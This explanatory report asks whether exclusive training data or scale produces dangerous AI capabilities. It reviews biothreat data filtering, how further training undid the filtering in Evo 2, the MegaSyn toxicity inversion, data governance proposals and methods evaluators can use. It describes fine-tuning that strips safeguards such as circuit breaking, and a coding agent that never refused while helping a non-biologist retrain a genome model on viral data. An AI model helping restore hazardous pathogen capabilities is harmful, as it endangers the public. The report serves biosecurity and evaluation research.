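The missing test for Sec-Gemini would score Gemini and a rival model, each with and without Google's security databases. If both models improved by about the same amount with the databases, the advantage would come from access to them. If Gemini led even without them, the cause could be its training or its general ability.

Testing what a model learned from private code is harder, because the main exploit benchmarks use open-source software that every developer can train on, such as Firefox, Linux and the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Microsoft would make a better test case, because GitHub's training data includes its employees' coding sessions, which probably contain pieces of internal code. An evaluator could ask a Microsoft model and a rival with similar coding scores to find recently discovered flaws in Windows and in Linux. Both models would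 have the same budget, no access to databases, and only the finished programs, without the source code. If the Microsoft model did much better on Windows but not on Linux, it would probably have learned something from private code that its rival could not.

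## What happens to a dangerous capability when its data is removed?

The closest evidence comes from biology, where researchers have trained models with and without data about dangerous viruses and measured what the models could not do without it. Most of this data is public, so the results show how much an ability depends on particular data, regardless of who holds it. Nobody has published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in whether they trained on one company's street photographs or private code.

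### Filtering text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, provides the cleanest comparison. The researchers trained language models from scratch on web text, including documents relevant to biological weapons for some models and leaving them out for others.

The researchers first had another model pick out technical terms from thousands of scientific papers on sensitive topics. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and a program flagged every document that contained at least two of them. On a mixed set of papers and web pages, the list caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to check flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set.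 Even the most compute-intensive version of this process added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with higher-quality and more specialised text in the last 50 billion. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the final one. The weak filter did the same to the main collection but used the classifier on the final one, removing 5% of it. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same number of tokens. They are therefore close to the twin in the counterfactual definition.

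O'Brien and colleagues tested models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, rather than asking for weapon instructions. The questions cover harmless biology that someone planning an attack would also need to know. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

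| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

Because guessing earns points, the raw drop understates the effect. A better measure is:

share of knowledge removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) ÷ (unfiltered score − 25)

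With the strong filter and separately rated answers, this comes to slightly more than 1, so the test detected no knowledge. On multiple choice, the strong filter removed about 42% and the weak filter about 50%. Part of the remainder may be skill at taking tests. The weak filter's higher figure is probably noise, since a score on 868 questions has a margin of error of about three points.

General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered scores by half a point on average, and the weak filter's gain came mostly from one test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage.

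However, these models knew little to begin with. The unfiltered one scored only 11 points above guessing on the harder version, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50% on the original questions. A leading model knows far more ordinary biology and reasons much better, so it might work out some of what a filter had removed, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

### How well the filter held up

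Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which usually defeats safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards.

One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, even though that training wasn't meant to restore the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change after the same training. This suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

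O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. The WMDP questions and papers, which are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous data, cost over $200,000 to put together.

The team also tried to suppress the knowledge by training models on documents full of false biology. This had little effect, and the filtered models often scored higher afterwards, perhaps because even wrong text made them more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

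### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering training data limits what a model learns in training, but it doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

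Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstract, so the two methods work best together. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a filtered model with web search would add little to the danger, because a person could use the same search tool. This argument is reasonable for facts that anyone can look up and understand, but less so when the material is long, technical or scattered over many papers. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of the weakness by storing sensitive biology in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users.

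Filtering seems to work for some kinds of behaviour and not others. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

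### Evo 2 without viral genomes

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next token. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters from every domain of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), and released the weights, code and training data. For safety, they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

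When prompted for the kinds of virus excluded from its training data, Evo 2 produced only random DNA, BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports. It was also poor at judging mutations in human viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter version's rankings of these mutations with laboratory measurements and found an average correlation of 0.034, where 0 means no relation. Yet Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations in human genes, including one linked to breast cancer, so the loss was fairly specific to the excluded viruses.

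The developers of ESM3, a protein model, got a similar result. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data noticeably lowered the model's scores on tests about viruses, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

The evidence from Evo 2 shows the effect of removing data less clearly than the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* does. It mostly compares Evo 2's scores on different kinds of virus, or compares Evo 2 with models of another design. It doesn't include an otherwise identical model trained on all the data, so some of Evo 2's weakness on the excluded viruses could come from those viruses being hard to model.

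### What further training restored

The excluded genomes are in public databases, so outsiders could train the model on them. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on a small collection of these genomes and, for safety, withheld parts of their method. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random scores about 4.

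| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the added viruses | Perplexity on viruses kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Further trained on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Further trained on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model was close to blind guessing on human viruses. Further training helped a great deal on the genomes it included, though memorisation may account for much of that gain. It helped only slightly on other genomes. The difference between 3.73 and 3.55 was not statistically significant. The version trained on viruses of bacteria is a control that shows how much of the gain came simply from more training.

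Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could spot mutations with a medically important effect in a virus that was missing from all their training data. The version further trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The other two did no better than guessing. Further training restored part of the ability, but the model still did much worse than an existing tool built for the task, which scored about 0.8.

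Wei and colleagues found that the ability returned quickly for close relatives of the added viruses, but slowly or not at all for more distant ones. After longer training, the correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had excluded no data.

They also found that Evo 2 already contained some of the information. A simple statistical model that used Evo 2's internal numbers, without changing its weights, could predict the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The statistical model had to learn from measured examples, so the original Evo 2 could not have made these predictions alone. Still, general patterns in DNA evidently carry over to viruses that a developer leaves out of the training data.

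Retraining is also getting easier. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to repeat the main part of the experiment in a weekend. The agent never refused. The gain on held-out viruses was again not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the current risk low because other public models already do better on some of the same tasks.

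The effects of filtering were therefore much more durable in the language models than in Evo 2. The tests are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason is that the language models had to relearn separate facts, while Evo 2 had already learned many of the regularities that viral genomes share with other DNA. This fits the earlier contrast between stored facts and skills.

### A small chemistry model with toxicity data

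An older case from chemistry shows that a model can be dangerous without large scale. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had a program called MegaSyn that proposed new drug molecules. It normally used toxicity data from animals to avoid dangerous side effects. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts that the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about misuse, and the company's scientists decided to see what would happen if MegaSyn looked for toxic molecules instead.

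In under six hours, the drug discovery model proposed 40,000 molecules that passed the company's threshold for predicted toxicity. They included known nerve agents and some potentially new compounds with even higher predicted toxicity, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons scientists find* (2022). The scientists published the episode as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022).

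MegaSyn worked despite its small size because its task was narrow. It only had to propose molecules and score them, and the toxicity data supplied most of what the scoring needed. It did not have to process questions, plan an attack or draw on knowledge outside chemistry. A test of general ability would have detected almost no capability, and a rule that covers only models above a certain amount of computing power would have exempted it.

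The figure of 40,000 overstates the danger, though. The results were predictions, and a model's predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike those it learned from. Many of the molecules might be less toxic than predicted, unstable or impossible to make. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still need the ingredients, which governments control for the best-known agents, as well as a laboratory, the skill to survive working in it and a way to deliver the weapon. States made nerve agents long before they had such software, so a longer list of candidates does not remove the hardest steps. The narrower danger is that it could help a capable group look for a compound that is not yet on any control list.

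The MegaSyn case also lacks a controlled comparison, because no version of the model was trained without toxicity data. It shows that a small model with the right data can be enough to produce a dangerous capability, but not how much the data contributed.

### Grading biological data by risk

If data is what limits such models, controlling the data may work better than controlling the models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. The public collection of protein structures it learned from, however, represents decades of laboratory work worth about $12 billion.

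*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., *Science*, February 2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of data about pathogens. A longer paper by Bloomfield and colleagues describes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (most biological data) |
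| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

Level 0 data would stay open, and the restrictions would tighten with each level. The milder restrictions would include logging who used the data and limiting how much one person can download. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that someone had checked. They could train models there but could not take out the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data.

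More than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to control such data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the proposal arrived while the Trump administration was pushing for speed and planning to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Some developers already exclude viral data voluntarily, but Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, said on LinkedIn that these developers are guessing because experts have not agreed on which data is risky (Euronews, 2026).

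The most common objection is that removing data would hold back science. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive AI systems learn from enormous amounts of general data, so excluding large parts of it would be a serious handicap. That report predates the five levels and discusses broader exclusions. According to an estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the new restrictions would cover only about 1% of biological data.

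Even a small share of the data can matter a great deal during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, supports graded access but questions how it would have worked in early 2020, when scientists needed data on a new virus within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. This exception would help only if someone had the authority to declare it almost immediately, before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

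Bloomfield and colleagues also question an assumption behind their own levels, that a model needs measurements of what a virus does before it can predict dangerous traits. Several models already predict from a virus's genome alone how well it will thrive. If larger models can predict dangerous traits this way too, restricting the measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision. The proposal also applies to new data, so it could not recall the public genomes that outsiders used to retrain Evo 2.

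Other proposals place the controls elsewhere. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that users be checked before they get access to the riskier tools. Righetti and colleagues want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, because software can't bypass a physical step so easily. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a review of a model's risks and benefits when a developer plans to train it on sensitive biological data. These measures are compatible, and since retraining can undo data filtering, relying on only one measure makes little sense.

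### Which lessons apply to maps, video and messages

The main result from *Deep Ignorance* should carry over to abilities that rest on stored facts. If a model recognises an unremarkable back street only because it trained on pictures of that street, leaving those pictures out should remove the ability and little else. The same applies to a private phone number a model has memorised.

The effect of removing the data might last longer than it did in biology. Black and colleagues could retrain Evo 2 because the missing genomes were public. An outsider who downloaded an open-weight model from Google would not have the full Street View archive to retrain it on. They could use Mapillary's photos or scraped pictures instead, but how much of the ability returned would depend on how well those images covered the same streets.

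Choosing what to remove would be much harder with street photographs than with text about biological threats. The text contains telltale vocabulary, and a small share of documents holds most of the dangerous knowledge. Street photographs have no such marker. Each is harmless by itself, but together they may let a model find someone's home, so a filter could not solve the problem by removing the riskiest 1%. A developer could blur faces and delete phone numbers, but it would have to drop most of the archive to remove the ability to recognise streets, and would lose whatever the archive contributes to navigation or to descriptions of places for blind users.

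Filtering out a developer's exclusive data would do little against skills that a model can learn from other data, such as reading road signs, inferring a writer's home town or comparing faces. For face comparison, deleting the list of named people that a program searches would be more effective.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can still use information filtered from its training data if that information appears in the prompt. This weakness is more serious for private data than for biology. A developer could keep every email out of training and still connect the finished model to a mailbox, as Google does with Gemini. The reassurance that people could look up the same information themselves applies to biology papers but not to a mailbox, which only the company and the account holder can search.

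Data levels would also need a different purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep hazardous data away from AI developers who do not yet have it. But the developer often already owns the street photographs, home videos or private messages, so restricting who may download them would not stop it from using them. A rule would have to limit which data the owner may train on or connect to a model. The secure computers proposed for pathogen data come closest to this, because they also control whether a model trained on them may be taken elsewhere.

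Outsiders would struggle to check whether such a rule had worked. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary datasets make it hard for outsiders to determine a model's abilities. Evo 2's developers published their training data and explained what they had excluded, which let other teams put the missing genomes back and measure the difference. If the data came from an exclusive archive, an outside team could test the finished model but could not repeat that experiment.

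## How can an evaluator tell whether data or scale produced a capability?

An outside evaluator who cannot retrain a model can still compare the model's scores with those of other models, test it on items that cannot have been in its training data, and test smaller models from the same developer. These methods can show that one cause is more likely than another. Proof requires retraining, which depends on the developer's cooperation.

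### Does the model beat its own general ability?

The cheapest method needs only published scores. For a single task, the evaluator plots many models' scores against a measure of their general ability and fits a line:

score = a + b × general ability + residual

Here a is the score the line predicts for a model with zero ability, b is the number of points gained per unit of ability, and the residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. In a hypothetical test on street photos, a = 10 and b = 0.5, so a model with a general ability of 60 should score 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. If it scores 58, its residual is 18, which would be three times as large as a typical residual of 6.

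A straight line fits scores near 0% and 100% poorly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses an S-shaped curve. The residual is still the actual score minus the predicted one.

Whether 18 points is a lot depends on how much models usually vary. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, found that in one group of tests, models' strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks typically moved their scores by about 12 points, twice the typical difference between the models' overall levels. If scores typically miss their predictions by 12 points, about one model in 15 would score at least 18 points above its prediction by chance.

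Searching through many scores also produces false alarms. With 15 models and 20 tasks there are 300 residuals. If they follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them, or about one of the 300, will be more than three times the typical size in either direction. To cut the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold to about 3.8 times the typical residual, or 23 points in the example. Naming the model and the task before looking is easier. If an evaluator predicts that one Google model will do unusually well on one street-photo test, the chance of a residual of at least +18 by luck is about 1 in 740.

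Each score also has its own margin of error. The number of test items needed to tell two models apart is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 10% from 15%, the evaluator needs about 680 items per model. With 100 photos, the usual number in GeoBench, the evaluator could reliably detect only a difference as large as 10% against 25%. The street-to-social comparison involves four scores instead of two, so it needs about twice as many photos of each kind.

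### How much one general factor explains

The residual test assumes that one number can summarise a model's general ability. Researchers check this by using factor analysis and related methods to find the single hidden quantity, called the general factor, that explains the most variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found 65.6%, and Epoch AI found about half in its own collection of recent benchmarks.

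The share depends heavily on which tests are included. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover only mathematics, coding and academic knowledge. The same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a harder test of general knowledge.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both makes abilities look more closely linked than they are. An evaluator should compare models released at about the same time, or add the release date to the formula.

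Even when general capability explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, a model can do much better or worse than predicted on particular tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a single capability number explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. On GeoBench, one of the exceptions, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse, which the paper calls "weak evidence" that Google DeepMind puts more effort into images and Anthropic into code.

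This is the closest thing to a published residual test of the street-imagery hypothesis, and it can't separate a street archive from better eyesight. A fairer version would add a second measure:

score = a + b × general ability + c × image ability + residual

If Gemini's advantage disappeared once image ability was included, better vision would explain it. Otherwise, the cause would be something specific to places. The image tests would have to exclude place recognition, and the evaluator should also leave GeoBench out of the ability estimate so that its score doesn't help predict itself. Zhu held out each benchmark in turn in this way. With the simple linear methods that fitted best, several factors explained 81% of the variation in the held-out economic benchmarks, compared with 77% for a plain average of the other scores. This gain was small, and it disappeared with another class of methods.

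An evaluator who finds a gap between a model's score and the score its general ability predicts cannot tell the cause from the gap alone. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test based on an obscure board game, charts each model's actual score against its predicted one. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped suddenly. Epoch traced the jump to heavy use of a single card that let the model skip much of the strategy, and then banned the card. Someone who had only the scores might have suspected that OpenAI had trained on the game.

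The test can also miss a real effect. If a huge video archive raised a model's general ability along with its score on the task, the residual would stay near zero.

### Probes for memorisation

A memorisation probe removes the clues a model could reason from and leaves only something it might recognise. In its tweet test, Anthropic gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users, without their posts, and asked where the users lived. The models' median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York, so none of them had learned which pseudonym belonged to which place.

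This rules out only one kind of memory. The makers of the tweet collection had replaced every real username with an invented one, so a model trained on the original tweets would also have failed the probe. To test a model from X's owner, an evaluator would need to use the real usernames.

Another test uses material from after the model's training data ends. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Street View images from three years. City-level accuracy was 79.2% for images from 2014, 84.6% for 2019 and 82.5% for 2024. The models had been released before the 2024 images, and accuracy was even higher on photos the researchers had taken themselves, so the models evidently did not need to have seen the exact picture. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) had models fill in missing stretches of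 people's recorded routes and similarly found no significant difference between routes from before and after the cutoff.

Comparisons of items from before and after a model's training cutoff can miss a difference, because the model's knowledge can become sparse long before the cutoff date its developer states. Some of the "before" items may then be as new to the model as the "after" items. A more serious problem is that a photo from 2024 usually shows a street that already existed in 2019, so new photos do not test whether a model remembers the place.

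### Probes for coverage

To test for memory of places, an evaluator can compare locations inside and outside the data owner's coverage, and subtract the same gap for a rival:

coverage effect = (O_in − O_out) − (R_in − R_out)

O is the success rate of the owner's model and R is the rival's. In an invented example, the owner's model finds 14% of covered streets and 8% of uncovered ones, while the rival finds 10% and 8%. The coverage effect is (14 − 8) − (10 − 8) = 4 percentage points. Subtracting the rival's gap corrects for covered streets being easier for any model. Reliably detecting an effect this small would take about 1,750 photos each of covered and uncovered streets.

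An evaluator would learn the most by testing places that the exclusive archive covers and public collections do not. Mapillary's coverage is a rough guide to what is public. *GeoContext* (2026) reports that it is dense in Western Europe and North America and thin in places that regulate street photography or have few contributors, with the largest gap in mainland China. Street View also lacks coverage there, so an evaluator would have to look for smaller gaps in Mapillary's coverage elsewhere.

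*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found a hint of the predicted effect. Researchers in South Korea compared models' accuracy on 270 photos they had taken themselves with accuracy on Street View images. Some models placed fewer of the new photos within 1 km, and Gemini's score fell the most, which the researchers thought might be a sign of earlier exposure to Street View images. But most models did better on the new photos at 100 metres and at 20 km, probably because the photos were sharper and their text was easier to read. The evidence is weak because the drop appeared at only one of three distances and the test used only 270 new photos.

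The Korean study also shows why a test needs a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Some small models beat larger ones at the 20 km threshold because they answered "Seoul" too often and many of the photos were taken there.

*Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics* (2025) tested how well three models could locate photos from public and non-public collections. GPT-4V placed 70% of the photos in a public Tokyo collection correctly at street level, but all three models did much worse on the non-public collections. The paper also includes pairs of similar-looking scenes in which the models located only the public one. Exposure to the public photos during training is a likely reason, but because the pairs were selected, they can't show how much of the gap it explains.

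A system may also recognise the photographer instead of the place. *Where or Who?* (2026) found that in four of the five geolocation benchmarks it checked, 56% to 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. One system located a test photo by matching it to the same person's other pictures, and missed by thousands of kilometres without them. Photos for a coverage probe should therefore come from people whose pictures are not in any training set.

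### Comparing sizes within one developer

A developer's small and large models often share much of their training data, so comparing them can show roughly how a capability changes with size alone. If the capability improves steeply with size, scale matters. If the data owner's small model does nearly as well as its large one, while a rival's small model does badly, the owner's data becomes a more likely explanation.

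To measure the effect of computing power alone, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for model families whose members were built with the same data and methods. It found enough information for only three, all of them Meta's Llama models. Ten times the computing power added between 0.28 and 0.46 units on the paper's capability scale, depending on the family. For comparison, the leading models across all developers gained about 0.55 units a year. The effect of computing power is therefore uncertain even when the data is fixed.

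The paper's analysis of computing power excludes distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, and an evaluator should exclude them too.

In tests of 25 models by Grainge and colleagues, Google's Gemma models consistently failed to give a direct location, even though they ought to be the best family for testing Google's data because Google publishes their sizes. Alibaba's Qwen models did answer. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, named the right city for 29.0% of photos and did better than the smaller Qwen models.

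A capability that rises steeply with model size may still come from the exclusive data, because larger models also memorise more of the same data. Comparing a developer's models across sizes is informative mainly when an evaluator can also compare them with a rival's family of models of known sizes.

### Retraining without the data

If the developer cooperates, an evaluator can compare the model with a twin trained without the exclusive data. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) specifies that the twin should be trained using the same procedure and the same random choices. The paper also describes image generators designed so that a source can be removed exactly without retraining, but a developer has to build the model that way from the start.

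Two training runs on identical data produce different models when their random choices differ. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) kept two runs identical down to the last bit, then changed one training example. At the end of training, the distance between the two models' weights was 44.1% of the distance between runs with different random seeds. Measured by how far the loss rises between one model and the other, the difference was only 3.0% of that between runs with different seeds. An evaluator should therefore measure the ability itself, and repeat the training with several seeds when the expected effect is small.

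The filtered training runs in biology used models of about 7 billion parameters. Few developers would retrain a leading model to answer a safety question, but smaller stand-ins may be enough. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally affected small and large models in similar ways, even when the small model was 175 times smaller. Predictions from models 370 times smaller were poor. The relationship held even for some models too small to beat random guessing, so a stand-in might be useful before it can recognize any places, although the study did not test place recognition.

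Some developers already make such comparisons for commercial reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer tested individual data sources with small training runs, each using half its data from the established mixture and half from the new source. Adding a geolocation test to such runs would take little extra effort.

Average scores can hide which facts a model loses when it is retrained without some of its data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that linked pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Without those sentences, the model lost 261 of the 3,221 facts tested, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, because it also got some new ones right. For instance, once Warsaw was no longer a tempting wrong answer, a model could correctly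 choose Prague as the Czech capital. An evaluator who removes a street archive from the training data should record which streets the model can no longer find, as well as the change in its average score.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Data attribution tries to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. The best-known method, the influence function, gives each training example z a score for its effect on a test question q:

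influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L lists how the loss changes as each weight changes. The score is high if the weight adjustments that help the model with z would also help it with q. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so all practical methods approximate it.

Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to check three such approximations. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant. For one point of grammar, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the pattern the model had learned. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten contained both names in the fact when the model had trained on a general collection of text, and at most 26% when it had trained on Wikipedia. With one method on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the names. For a question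 about the capital of France, such an example might be a sentence about Paris that never mentions France.

Other results are mixed. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in the training data, removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each fact and retrained. The model then repeated the false facts less often than when simpler methods had chosen the examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data.

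The scores are getting easier to compute. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four H200 chips. In a separate check on GPT-2, their best method's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects of removing training sequences one at a time. But the GPT-2 check used only 512 short sequences, and the larger model's run scored only 512 longer ones, about 260,000 tokens in total. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 38 million times as large.

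Influence functions also score examples one at a time, so each of a thousand photographs of the same street may score near zero even though the model would fail if all of them were removed. Attribution is therefore better at suggesting what to remove than at proving what an archive contributed. If it traced a model's correct guess about a back street to Street View pictures of that street, the developer would know which pictures to leave out in a retraining experiment.

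### Other explanations to rule out

Later training can change an ability without any change in the original data. In Bellingcat's test with the Dutch beach, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking did worse than OpenAI's older models and chose a beach in France, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A developer could also improve a model's scores by rewarding it for playing GeoGuessr well. Testing the model before and after this training would separate its effect from that of the original data, though the rewards can also introduce exclusive data.

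Evaluators should report how often a model fails to answer, along with its accuracy when it does answer, because a model may be able to do a task it refuses. Gemma's failures may have been refusals or badly formatted answers, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone.

Tools can raise a score, so the evaluator also needs a run without them. Jay and colleagues, for example, built agents that could look at Street View while refining their guesses.

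Substitutes are the hardest to rule out, because a rival may have licensed or scraped similar data. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) estimated how a model's loss would change if a developer left out each of 22 text collections in turn, based on how many similar passages the others contained. For most, including a large collection of books, the predicted loss hardly changed. The main exception was FreeLaw, a collection of legal texts that had few close matches elsewhere. These are statistical predictions, not retraining results, but an evaluator could count close matches for street photographs in a similar way to judge how exclusive an archive is.

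If the rival has a substitute for the archive, the two developers' models may score the same even though street photographs produced the ability in both. Retraining the owner's model with the substitute in place of its archive would show whether exclusive ownership matters. Finding out whether the ability comes from street photographs at all would require retraining the model without either.

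## Do current evaluations test for these dangers?

A test has to reveal an ability before evaluators can ask whether data or scale produced it. Leading developers test for dangers involving weapons, hacking and loss of control, but their safety frameworks do not track the ability to locate, identify or watch people. These developers address that ability mainly by setting usage rules and training models to refuse requests to use it, though Anthropic has started to measure parts of it directly.

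### What the safety frameworks track

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the frameworks that Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI, published in 2025. None of the five lists location inference, identification of people or surveillance as a danger to track. The last column shows where each developer deals with them instead.

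| Developer | Tracked dangers | Where it deals with locating, identifying and watching people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Usage policies and refusal training |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, evasion of human control | Prohibited-use policy |
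| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Usage policy and tests of safeguards |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | Acceptable-use policy |
| SpaceXAI | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control | Acceptable-use policy |

OpenAI's criteria partly explain the omission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Finding strangers' homes from their photos is plausible and measurable, but it may not qualify as severe or novel. OpenAI reserves "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while stalking harms one person at a time. Skilled investigators could also already find many homes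 without AI. A model that made stalking easy for everyone could therefore still fall outside the framework.

Anthropic sets a similar bar. Its policy on catastrophic risks defines them as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". To keep that policy focused on the risks it considers most important, Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

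Google DeepMind has more room to add surveillance as a risk area. In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier of capability levels for harms that are significant but not severe. It has defined these levels only for weapons and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but it is still looking for other areas of risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the new tier but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. This reliance is a particular problem for exclusive data, because Google may be the only one who knows there is something to look for.

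When Google DeepMind judges how much risk a release adds, it considers what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, the release adds little risk. This rule would work well for an ability that only Google's model had, because the company could not point to other models to lower its estimate of the added risk. But somebody would have to measure the ability first.

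Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop insiders from misusing the capabilities it tracks, which are weapons, hacking and manipulation. That judgment applies less well to surveillance, because some employees might also have access to the private records that make the model dangerous.

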